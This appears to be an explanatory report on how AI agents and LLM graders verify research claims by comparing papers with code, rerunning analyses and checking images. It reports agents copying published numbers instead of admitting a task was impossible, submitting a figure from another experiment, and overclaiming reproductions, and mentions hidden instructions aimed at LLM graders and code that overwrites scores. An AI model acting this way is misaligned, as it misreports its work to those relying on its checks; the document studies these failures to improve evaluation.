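An agent that opens files as it needs them doesn't have to fit a whole repository into one prompt, but it does have to find the relevant code. This is hard for small models trained to match text with code. Xu and colleagues gave such models a sentence from a paper and all the functions in its project, 681 on average. The highest score for ranking the correct function first was 46%, and the highest for including it in the top five was 71%. The task doesn't test whether a model would notice a subtle conflict between the sentence and the function.

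Larger models can explore more freely, and one difficulty then is false alarms. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, published in September, tested three systems on 96 research projects produced by AI agents. Manual checks found a conflict between report and code in 28 of them. All three systems used GPT-5.4: ReAgent, which the researchers built; OpenAI's coding agent Codex; and an adaptation of the detector by Luo and colleagues. The published accuracy and recall for reading the code, without running it, imply these counts:

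| System | Projects with a conflict, flagged (of 28) | Projects without one, flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted detector | 28 | 66 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |

The adapted detector found every project with a conflict because it flagged 94 of the 96 projects. ReAgent, which turns the report into structured claims and then links each one to specific code and settings, was far more selective. Even so, about two in five of its flags were wrong. Strong models had much higher precision in *SCICOQA*, but the unit was different. Here precision is counted by project, so a single false report is enough to get a sound project wrongly flagged.

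Reading the code was useful even when the results were reproducible. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported results of 33 projects, but in eight of them the code still contradicted the text. ReAgent found seven of the eight by reading. In one project elsewhere in the study, the report credited one technique with reducing error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different one.

In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used agents based on GPT-5.5 in a real review process to check the code for 133 tables and figures in 36 accepted papers. Human reviewers approved 20 requests for authors to explain or fix something. Missing code was the problem in 14 of these, though 9 came from a single paper.

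The researchers later repeated the audit with GPT-5.6 Sol on the ten papers that had received requests, with and without a checklist in which the authors explained how to reproduce each result. For one table, the instructions were to start from saved results, and the agents did so in all three runs with the checklist. In a run without it, an agent traced the values back to the supplied datasets and found that the code that generated them used a different threshold from the one in the paper, although the table itself matched. The authors' instructions saved the other agents time but led them away from the discrepancy.

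Selective reading also makes it risky to report that code is missing. In a follow-up check, an agent reported that a calculation was missing because it wasn't in the script the authors named. A human reviewer found it elsewhere in the repository and withdrew the complaint. To show that a step is missing, an agent has to search everywhere it could be, and selective reading is meant to avoid that exhaustive search.

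Results also varied between runs. In three audits of the same 39 tables and figures, all using the checklist, the agents decided that 22, 25 and 21 of them needed action from the authors. None of these studies used a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, so current systems may do better.

### What a comparison of paper and code leaves out

Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude ordinary bugs, which they treat as independent of the paper's description. Suppose an indexing mistake makes a program skip the last 100 test images. A paper wouldn't normally describe how the program loops over images, so nothing in the text contradicts the code, but the reported accuracy may still be wrong.

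In practice, bugs are hard to separate from differences between the paper and the code. In one real case in the dataset, a penalty should apply to negative values, but the code sets them to zero and penalizes positive ones instead. This is probably a bug, but it counts as a difference because the paper gives the formula. A grader asked only to compare the paper with the code may catch mistakes of this kind and miss those in steps that the paper doesn't describe.

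The dataset also excludes mismatched default settings if a user can select the paper's values through a configuration file or a command. This avoids trivial complaints. But being able to run the code with a learning rate of 0.001 doesn't prove that the authors used that value.

In this benchmark, the researchers excluded the figures, most data files and the saved outputs of notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) from the models' input. So a model couldn't notice, for example, if a notebook's saved output showed 88% accuracy but the paper reported 91%.

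Comparing the paper with the code also cannot show that the reported numbers came from this version of the code, as Shen and colleagues point out. Authors may clean up or extend a repository after publication, and some of the repositories in *SCICOQA* are reimplementations by other people. In the scaled layer example, someone may have added the sigmoid after the published experiments, in which case the paper describes them correctly, or the authors may have used it throughout and forgotten to mention it. The commit history, which records changes to the code, might show when the line was added. Linking the code to the published numbers requires further evidence, such as logs from the original runs. Running the code again can at least show whether it still produces those numbers.

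## What does it take to check a claim that rests on supplementary files?

Checking a claim that rests on supplementary files takes seven steps. The checker isolates the claim, finds the file and line that produce it, verifies the version and rebuilds the software environment. The checker then runs the code, confirms that the output matches the reported value within a stated tolerance, and asks whether the analysis supports the claim's wording. This last step matters because a false claim can pass the other six.

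### An invented example

A company tests reminder messages in an online course by assigning people at random to receive them or not. It reports that completion rose from 61.1% (368 of 602 people) without reminders to 68.9% (415 of 602) with them, with z = 2.85 and p = 0.004. Here z is the difference between the two rates divided by its standard error:

z = (0.689 − 0.611) / √(0.689 × 0.311/602 + 0.611 × 0.389/602) = 2.85

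The text is consistent, in that the percentages match the counts, z matches the percentages and p matches z. The company also supplies its data and a script that reproduces every number.

But an early line in the script silently drops 40 people who received reminders and never finished the course. It keeps another 187 who received reminders and didn't finish, and it drops nobody from the other group. With the 40 people restored, the completion rate with reminders is 415 of 642, or 64.6%, z falls to 1.28, and p rises to about 0.20. The gain shrinks from 7.8 percentage points to 3.5, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 8.9, so this trial doesn't show that reminders help, although they may.

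### From the claim to a line of code

Isolating the claim means writing down exactly which number must be reproduced, for which group and under which settings. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) do this in *RECLAIM* for 100 machine-learning papers whose results AI agents then try to reproduce. For one paper, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% for a named model on a named test set. They fix each target before any agent starts, so nobody can later pick a number because it happens to match.

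This step fails if the target is too narrow. In the reminder example, the company claims a difference between the groups, but a checker could confirm "415 of 602" without testing that difference.

Next, the checker looks for the code that produces the number. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* makes this easier by requiring a README file that links each program to the tables and figures it creates. Some packages lack this code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes one that contained saved results but no script. A checker can also stop too soon. In the reminder script, the line that calculates z is correct, but the line that selects the participants contains the fault.

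A version check should establish that the supplementary files are the ones that produced the published result. The American Economic Association treats the package its data editor accepts as the version of record. Without such a record, a package's saved results can differ from what its code produces. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) examined 10 tables that none of the tested systems could reproduce. For five of them, the package contained the saved results used in the original paper, but rerunning the code gave different results.

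### Running the code and comparing the result

A rebuilt environment has the same software, versions and settings as the original. The AEA Data Editor's *Preparing your files for verification* tells authors to assume that others have none of their setup and may use a different operating system. The association's outside checkers are not allowed to take code or instructions from the author, so they test whether the package works without private help.

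Many packages of supplementary code and data don't run as supplied. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* lists scripts that looked for folders on the author's computer, relied on outdated versions of software packages, or needed Stata, a commercial statistics program. In *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), 46 of the 65 errors people encountered in uncurated repositories came from problems such as missing files, broken dependencies and unclear instructions. A failure to run the code isn't evidence for or against the paper's claim.

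A successful run shows that this code produces this output from these data, but it can mislead if the reported number wasn't calculated. A script may print a stored value, or an AI agent may copy the number from the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore have a language model trace every reported number to the run that produced it, and a copied or hard-coded number scores zero. Code can also run without errors and still be wrong. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* found a script that gave incorrect counts because of a stray plus sign and a missing term in a sum.

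The comparison needs a tolerance, because small differences are often harmless. In the reminder example, z is 2.84 instead of 2.85 under another common formula, which pools the two groups to estimate the standard error. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, set their rule in advance. They counted a result as precisely reproducible if every statistic matched, and as approximately reproducible if every statistic was within 15% of the original and the p-value was within 0.05.

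Whether the claim passes depends on which statistics the checker compares. Restoring the 40 people lowers the completion rate with reminders by 6%, well within the 15% limit. But it lowers the difference between the groups by 55% and moves the p-value by almost 0.20, so the claim fails on both. The rule would also allow a p-value to move from 0.03 to 0.07, even though the result would no longer be significant.

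Even when software runs, there may be nothing to compare its output with. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) has a separate category, "unverifiable", for software that runs but comes without reference results or guidance on reading its output.

### Does the analysis support the wording?

The company claims that reminders raised completion. To support that claim, the analysis has to compare everyone assigned to get reminders with everyone assigned to go without. Statisticians call these people the intention-to-treat sample. Dropping people because they didn't finish automatically raises the completion rate.

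Some exclusions are reasonable. If the 40 people had enrolled twice by mistake, removing the duplicates would be right, but the company would need to apply the same rule to both groups and report it. The code may not show why the 40 people were removed, so the checker may have to ask.

In two real cases, repeating the original calculation exactly would have repeated its errors. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) recalls Reinhart and Rogoff's influential 2010 paper, which linked government debt above 90% of GDP to much slower growth. A later reanalysis found a spreadsheet error, selective exclusion of available data and unusual weighting, and correcting them substantially weakened the result. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) describes a study whose code gave the same value to people recorded as "white" and people recorded as "other". Fixing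 that significantly changed the main findings.

### Which grader would notice?

The table shows what different graders could discover in the reminder example.

| Grader | Evidence | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | A consistent report | Passes the claim, or at most asks about exclusions |
| Multimodal, without files | The same report, with a chart that matches it | Passes the claim |
| Reads the code but has no data | The line that drops people | May notice while tracing the number, but can't tell how many people it affects |
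| Runs the script and compares | Output that matches the report | Passes the claim |
| Also compares the raw data with the analyzed sample | 1,244 people before the script runs, 1,204 after | Finds the missing 40 and can recalculate z |

The grader that only runs the script is in some ways the most misleading. It can truthfully report that it reproduced the result, which sounds more convincing than a text-only assessment, but it has missed the same fault. The grader that reads the code has a better chance of catching it, although the undisclosed exclusion is a paper omission, the type of discrepancy that models found hardest to detect in *SCICOQA*.

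Counting rows takes little effort and doesn't require the grader to understand the script. Medical researchers do something similar when they pool data from several trials. *Developing a multivariable prediction model to support personalized selection*, a plan for combining depression trials, first checks whether each dataset includes everyone assigned to a treatment, then compares averages and counts in the data with those in the article.

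If the company had deleted the 40 rows before sharing the data, every grader in the table would probably pass the claim. Finding the deletion would take an outside record, such as the enrollment log, though gaps in the participant numbers might also reveal it. The American Economic Association's policy reduces this risk by requiring the programs that turn raw data into the analyzed dataset, and the raw data themselves where authors can share them.

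### Reproduction, robustness, replication and validity

People often use "replicated" to mean several things. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes reproducibility, robustness and replicability. Validity is a further question of whether the study's design and measures can support the claim.

| Level | Question | Reminder example |
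|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Do the same data and analysis give the same result? | Yes, z = 2.85 |
| Robustness | Do other reasonable analyses of the same data agree? | No, including everyone gives z = 1.28 |
| Replication | Does a new study find the same thing? | Unknown without another trial |
| Validity | Do the design and measures justify the claim? | Not as analyzed, because the exclusion depends on the outcome |

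The boundary between robustness and validity isn't always clear. Here the exclusion is better described as a mistake, but if it were defensible, the fall in z would show that the result depends on a debatable choice.

The Center for Open Science coordinated much of SCORE, a program that tested social and behavioral research published from 2009 to 2018. For the program's reproduction work, Miske and colleagues assessed 143 papers and found that 53.6% were precisely reproducible and 73.5% were at least approximately reproducible.

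In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 studies. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes matched less often, with only 34% of estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Analysts differed in how they selected participants and handled missing values, among other choices. An LLM grader that gets a different number from one alternative analysis therefore hasn't necessarily found an error.

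Replication was harder still. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151 of 274 claims (55.1%). The three samples differ, so these rates don't measure how many claims pass one level but fail the next. The Center for Open Science also reports that measures of credibility were only weakly related across the program, so success at one level is poor evidence of success at another.

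### Are the data genuine?

Rerunning an analysis can't show that its data are genuine, because a script treats real and invented rows alike.

Such a check would not establish where the data came from, because that takes records or witnesses from outside the dataset. For example, a widely reported paper claimed that materials scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with AI. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*.

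Forensic checks can still find suspicious patterns, such as repeated blocks of rows, impossible dates or measurements that should be related but aren't. In *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a pooled analysis of fertility trials, researchers used a 31-item tool that covers unusual patterns, correlations, baseline characteristics and the order in which people joined each group. They asked for data on everyone in the trials, including people the original reports left out, and raised any discrepancies with the people who had supplied the data.

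Access to individual records seems to make a large difference to how many problems a check finds. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites an audit of such records that found false data in 44% of 153 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. It also cites a method that needs only the published baseline characteristics and checks whether random assignment could plausibly have produced them. That method flagged about 1.6% of 5,087 trials. The samples and thresholds differ, so the gap is only suggestive, and submissions to one journal don't represent all trials.

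A check that finds nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the data are genuine, because fabricated records can look statistically plausible. Patterns such as repeated rows don't prove fraud, since an honest copying mistake can also produce them.

### What image checks can find

Image-checking software is best at finding copies. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-year trial of Imagetwin at the American Society for Microbiology's 15 journals. The software looks for repeated images within a paper and compares the paper's images with a database of published ones. Staff used it alongside older checks for splicing and uneven editing.

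Of 2,627 accepted manuscripts, 410 had image concerns, including 248 with duplicated images. Most problems were honest mistakes, such as a placeholder that an author forgot to replace. The journals revoked six acceptances because authors couldn't explain the problem or supply the original data. Staff had to check each of the software's matches by eye. The software couldn't find problems in graphs or line drawings, so it wouldn't have helped with the charts in most business reports.

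Checking figures against a database can reveal problems that nobody could see in a single submission. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) used Imagetwin and visual inspection to check 608 studies of bleeding around the brain. They classed 243 as problematic, nearly all because of images. In 133 articles, a figure overlapped with one in another article. These rates come from one troubled field and shouldn't be applied to science in general.

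Newly generated images are harder to catch because there may be no original to match. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter 52 real images of tumors and western blots (which show proteins as dark bands) so that each reversed the apparent result. Twenty-four experienced researchers judged the real and altered images correctly 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. They flagged 38.5% of the forgeries and the same share of the real images.

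The best of three commercial detectors had an AUC of 0.79, meaning it had a 79% chance of rating a random forgery as more suspicious than a random real image. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers discarded failed forgeries and studied only two kinds of image, so the test doesn't show how often a forger would succeed.

Detectors did even worse on diagrams and charts. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors built for general images on scientific figures, both real and AI-generated. The most sensitive detector flagged 15.3% of the fakes, but also 11.3% of the real figures. Training on scientific figures helped only partly. One detector trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana recognized 97.6% of that generator's fakes, but only 28.4% of those from OpenAI's generator.

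False alarms are a serious problem because most submitted images are presumably real. In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) found that a free detector caught 95.8% of AI-generated blots but also flagged 45.8% of real ones. If 20 of every 1,000 submitted blots were fake, the detector would flag about 19 fakes and 449 real images, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct.

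Asking for the original evidence is more useful. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require uncropped raw images and check their metadata, which can record when and how a camera or instrument produced them. A grader can redraw a chart from its data. Both checks make forgery harder, though a forger who also fakes the raw files could still pass them.

### When the files are missing or restricted

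The procedure often stops before anyone can run anything. Miske and colleagues could get data for only 24.0% of 600 papers. Of the papers they could test, 73.5% were at least approximately reproduced, but the share falls to 17.5% if every paper they couldn't test counts as a failure. The lower figure shows how rarely an outsider could confirm a result. A grader should record a missing file as "not checked", because it is not evidence that the claim is false.

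Machine-learning researchers share more of their supporting files. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI classifier to check what was released with 687 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. About 33% came with code, data and the trained model, 44% lacked the trained model and 13% lacked code. However, *Position* (2026) reports that the share of accepted papers with accessible code has recently fallen at leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences.

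For confidential data, the American Economic Association asks whether its data editor or an outside checker can see a private copy. It generally rejects promises to supply data "upon request" if the authors decide who gets the data. Secure data centers and synthetic datasets are other options. Synthetic datasets imitate the real records, so a checker can use them to test the code but not to confirm what the real records contain.

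The World Bank's *AI, transparency, and trust* describes TRACE, a system that produces signed records of analyses run on restricted data. A reader can verify who signed a record without seeing the data, but still has to trust the signer. If an LLM is grading the paper, sending personal records to an outside model provider may break the terms of access. The operator may have to run the model inside the secure environment or show it only the code and summary results.

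Licenses can block a check even when every file is available. The checker may lack a paid program such as Stata, or the data's owner may forbid redistribution. The American Economic Association requires authors to let others use the deposited files for replication, but authors can't give that permission when someone else holds the rights.

Long computations force checkers to compromise on how much they test. Salunkhe and colleagues limit each paper to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor used for AI, or $192 of computing time at their rate of $2 an hour. To stay within the limit, they test the cheapest experiment that still supports the paper's central claim. The computing time is hard to plan because only 20 of the 100 papers gave enough information to take it directly from the text. Starting from saved intermediate results is faster, but leaves the steps that produced those results unchecked.

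Finally, running supplementary code on an ordinary computer is risky because a stranger wrote it. It could delete files, steal passwords or, in an automated grading system, overwrite the file where the grader stores its scores. Comments in the code may also contain instructions aimed at an LLM grader, like those some authors hide in papers as white text.

The usual protection against harmful code in a submission is a sandbox, an isolated environment that the operator can delete afterwards. It should contain copies of the submission but no passwords, scores or other people's work, and it should limit memory and running time. Blocking internet access stops the code from sending data out, but also from downloading the packages it needs. The operator can install those first, ideally also in isolation because installers run code too, and disconnect the sandbox before running the analysis.

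## How reliably can AI agents rerun published analyses?

AI agents can rerun a published analysis very reliably if its code and data are complete and in working order. On two 2026 benchmarks of this kind, the best agents got 93% to 100% of the tasks right. They do much worse when something is missing. In a test on machine-learning papers, no agent reproduced more than 15% of those released without code. Even a perfect rerun doesn't show that the analysis is correct. In an audit of 110 economics and political science articles, 85% were reproducible, yet about a quarter contained coding errors.

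The table compares four benchmarks. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced CORE-Bench v1.1 in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. SocSci-Repro-Bench comes from *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, and RECLAIM from Salunkhe and colleagues. The PaperBench scores date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

| Benchmark | Task | What counts as success | Best published result |
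|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Run the supplied code on the supplied data | Correct answers to questions about the output | 100% of 39 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| SocSci-Repro-Bench | The same, for social science | The same | 93.4% of 221 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| RECLAIM | Reproduce a paper's central result from whatever its authors released | The right number, within a tolerance, from the agent's own run | 41% of papers with code, data and trained model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash); 15% of papers without code (Muse Spark 1.2) |
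| PaperBench | Rebuild a paper's experiments without the authors' code | Credit on a detailed rubric | 27%, compared with 41% for human experts |

### Packages that already work

In CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In 2024, the best agent solved 19% of the tasks in the hardest version. The developers declared the benchmark solved in December 2025, after Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

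Much of the improvement came from the scaffold, the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Corrections to the grading added another 17 points. On the revised benchmark, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% with CORE-Agent. But the only perfect score came from Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent, so no scaffold is best for every model.

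Nadgir and colleagues also tested 12 agents on 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science. Two agents solved every task, and the lowest score was 84.2%.

Of 56 classified failures on the main benchmark, the agent calculated or reported the wrong quantity in 18 and ran out of time in 17, usually after repeated attempts at a repair. It gave up in seven and couldn't install the required software in six. In one run, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of broken links. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment.

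Agents reached a correct answer 95.2% of the time when they made targeted repairs to the original code, and 67.8% of the time when they replaced it with their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both. A grader that rewrites the code should say so, because it is no longer testing the published analysis.

The social-science benchmark covers 54 papers. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex answered 62.1%. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because it couldn't deal with missing software packages or file paths from the author's computer.

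The scores fall to 78.0% and 35.8% if a paper counts only when every task is right. Each paper has about four tasks, so 93.4% accuracy per task would give about 76% per paper (0.934⁴). The paper-level score is more relevant for a grader that has to vouch for a whole paper.

The researchers had already removed any result that didn't come out the same in three manual runs. The scores therefore measure how well agents handle working packages, not how often published research can be reproduced.

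Ordinary replication packages have more problems. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) reports that only one in five of the packages World Bank staff check reproduces as submitted. It also cites American Economic Association figures showing that checkers recommended only 31 of 404 conditionally accepted manuscripts without changes to the package.

Reproducibility also depends on whether a team starts from the final dataset or the raw data. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), 67 teams organized by the Institute for Replication checked 64 articles from the journal *Psychological Science*. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The hard part was reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data, excluded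 participants and built their variables.

### When code or models are missing

RECLAIM includes papers whose authors released only part of their material. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41% of the papers with all their material, 27% of those without a trained model, and 12% of those without code. Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced 15% of the papers without code.

These rates probably understate what the best agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. Some failures may also be due to problems in the papers, since nobody first confirmed that a person could reproduce the results.

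The agents made 400 attempts, and the researchers could confirm a reproduction in 73. These were the most common problems in the rest:

- In 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper could each explain this.
- In 63, it wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.
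- In 46, it ran the wrong experiment.
- In 38, it measured the wrong released file, such as a different version of the model.

Lack of computing time was rarely the cause. The average failed attempt used only 29% of its allowance.

In Replica, a newer set of tasks, agents must recreate a figure from a paper without seeing the original plot. It has 310 tasks from 100 papers, according to inherent (2026), the lab that built it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Faraday, a fairly small model trained on such tasks, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks held back from its training. None of the agents came close to a perfect score on the benchmark.

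Two other benchmarks set broader tasks. REPRO-Bench covers all the major findings of 112 social science papers, and its best published score is 36.6%, from 2025. ReplicatorBench (2026) tests replication, which, unlike reproduction, requires new data. The agent has to find those data itself and can earn partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints across 39 cases.

### When the agent can see the published result

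An agent that grades a paper normally has the paper, including the numbers it is supposed to verify. The paper helps the agent navigate the files, but the agent can also copy those numbers from it when the code fails to produce them.

SocSci-Repro-Bench includes ten tasks that are impossible because data or code is missing, and the correct response is to say so. Claude Code and Codex did this in every attempt when they weren't given the paper. When they were given it, they sometimes copied the published number instead, and the share of correct responses fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex. Their scores on the full set of tasks still rose slightly with the paper, so this failure can't be seen in the overall average.

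The researchers then gave the agents the paper and told them to look for the defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. Accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. The researchers attribute the decline to the leading instruction, but Claude Code's accuracy had already fallen by as much when it was given the paper alone. The instruction may have lowered Codex's accuracy, though ten tasks are too few to be sure.

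On the social science part of CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when the files identified the paper. When the researchers removed authors' names and titles, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The agents may have recalled or looked up some results when they could identify the paper, although the edits might also have made some packages harder to run.

An operator can reduce this risk by having one agent run the code and record the output without seeing the paper. A second agent, or a simple script, then compares that output with the published numbers.

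### Who grades the reproduction?

A benchmark needs a rule for deciding whether the agent's number matches. CORE-Bench's developers ran each analysis three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should usually fall. The standard formula for three runs is

mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the runs. If the runs give 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, then s is 0.01 and the accepted range is 0.77 to 0.87. If all three give exactly 0.82, then s is 0 and the rule rejects 0.8200001. The same rule can therefore reject a harmless rounding difference in one task and accept an error of several points in another.

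The grader marked correct answers wrong in eight tasks because of the rounding problem and some ambiguous questions. The developers removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. Correcting these grades and removing the task raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%.

Other faults made agents look better than they were. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the answer without running the analysis, for example by reading it from a saved output file. They also found 15 tasks with errors such as a wrong answer key. Most of these faults went unnoticed while agents were too weak to reach them.

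In RECLAIM, the model that traced each number to its run was Claude Sonnet 5. It scored every run from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a reproduction. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the model's scores. The researchers measured agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result was 0.82. If precision and recall were both 82%, the human graders would have rejected about 13 of the 73 reproductions that the model accepted. Only one person graded each run, so it's unclear how often two people would have disagreed.

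The agents' own verdicts were much less useful. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. In a reliability test on CORE-Bench, five agents reported an average confidence of 32.1% but were right 93% of the time. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

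Grading is also a concern in Replica, where an LLM grader with an automatically written rubric supplied the reward during Faraday's training. If the same grader produced the final scores, part of Faraday's lead may come from having learned what that grader scores highly. But Hughes reports that the grader's judgments agree with human assessments.

### Agents outside the benchmarks

Nadgir and colleagues had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without GPT-5.4 in Codex. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 sessions hit the three-hour limit. The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. The study measured time rather than accuracy, and the participants were members of the research team.

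Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) automated the process on a far larger scale. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* describes their system, which they ran on 4,452 packages from five leading economics journals. The system flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or about 78%.

An article counts toward the 78% if it has even one flagged mismatch, including one in an appendix. Flags aren't confirmed errors, so the figure doesn't mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. The system also tested how much results depend on individual data points. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

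The AI Replication Engine, another attempt to check research in bulk, automatically runs a study's code and writes a structured audit report. Bruno Barbarioli presented it at a 2026 conference that the World Bank helped organize, but the bank's summary of the event includes no test results.

### How a reproducible result can be wrong

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports an audit of 110 articles that 12 leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. Teams working with the Institute for Replication checked the articles, fixing file paths and installing missing software without counting these problems as failures. The reproduction rate was 85%, but 26 of the articles contained substantive coding errors.

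Both figures can be true because a rerun repeats any mistake in the code. In the earlier example of course reminders, the script reproduced every published number even though it had dropped 40 people.

In the audit, at least nine of the 26 articles with errors must have been reproducible, because a reproducibility rate of 85% leaves only 16 or 17 articles overall that weren't.

The real errors included large numbers of duplicated observations, mislabeled treatment variables and statistical models that differed from those in the article. Not all of these errors changed the conclusions. The teams probably missed others, because only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned them. The sample came from journals that enforce data sharing, and most teams chose their own article, so neither rate applies to research in general.

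Rewriting an analysis from scratch can expose mistakes that a rerun repeats. Teams did this for 23 analyses, using different statistical software, and found major differences in three and minor ones in ten. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tests AI agents on a similar task, writing new code for 48 social science papers.

### The World Bank's code review

Reading the code is another way to catch such errors. The World Bank's development impact team used to have colleagues review each other's code with checklists, but only about 15 people took part each quarter. The team has since turned the checklists into a "skill", a reusable set of instructions and reference material for a coding agent. The skill contains more than 60 checks and works in two phases.

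In the first phase, the researcher confirms that the folder contains no confidential data. The agent then reads the code and documentation, but doesn't open data, run scripts or change files. It reports the location of each problem, rates its severity as critical, high, medium or low, and recommends a next step.

The report also states whether the agent could fix the problem itself. The answer is "yes" for mechanical faults, "conditional" if the researcher must first supply information, and "no" if the fix requires a judgment about the analysis, such as whom to include in the sample. In the second phase, the researcher chooses which fixes to make, and version-control software records the changes so that anyone can reverse them.

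The checks focus on faults that don't produce an error message. In Stata, the command "merge m:m" can match the wrong records when identifiers aren't unique, and "duplicates drop, force" keeps the first record for each identifier and deletes the rest, even if they contain different information. The code may also fail to allow for similarities between people in the same village, despite a comment saying that it does.

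Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones tested the skill on a small artificial package containing these three errors. The skill rated all three as high severity and also found a file path that would work on only one computer. This shows that the procedure works on simple cases, but three errors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Because the agent doesn't open the data, it can warn that a merge is risky but can't tell whether the merge duplicated any rows.

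## Does a grader check more when it can run code and open files?

A grader with tools finds more errors if it uses them, but it may not use them without detailed instructions. In the main comparison, by Zubeldia and colleagues, a coding agent with a one-sentence prompt wrote no checking scripts and found 28.8% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. The same model found 36.7% without tools. With a detailed prompt, the agent wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0%. It still never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have.

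### 357 errors in 30 papers

The researchers took 15 astrophysics papers from April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from July 2026, all newer than the models' training data. They planted errors of four types at three levels of severity. These are examples from the astrophysics papers:

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A cited result of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | The paper credits an observed finding to simulations | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
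| Numbers | A ratio differs by 0.01 between abstract and body | A 200-fold speedup cuts 13 hours to 6 minutes | Two parts of a whole are 40% and 75% |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A sum becomes a product | A formula adds quantities with different units |
| General | A cross-reference points nowhere | A symbol for the length of an expanding phase now refers to a contracting one | The abstract says a method's cost grows steeply, and the body says it barely grows |

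Each paper had three altered copies, with one error of each type, and a clean copy for counting false alarms. A panel of three language models from different companies decided whether each review had caught the errors.

The twelve reviewer systems included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each working in a single call without tools. The researchers ran each model with two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and a detailed prompt of almost 6,000 words. They used the same two prompts with Claude Code, an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could read files, run Python and download preprints. The other four systems were three publicly available reviewers and the researchers' own system, Skepthical.

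### How Skepthical checks a paper

Skepthical divides the work among four modules, three of which must carry out specific checks.

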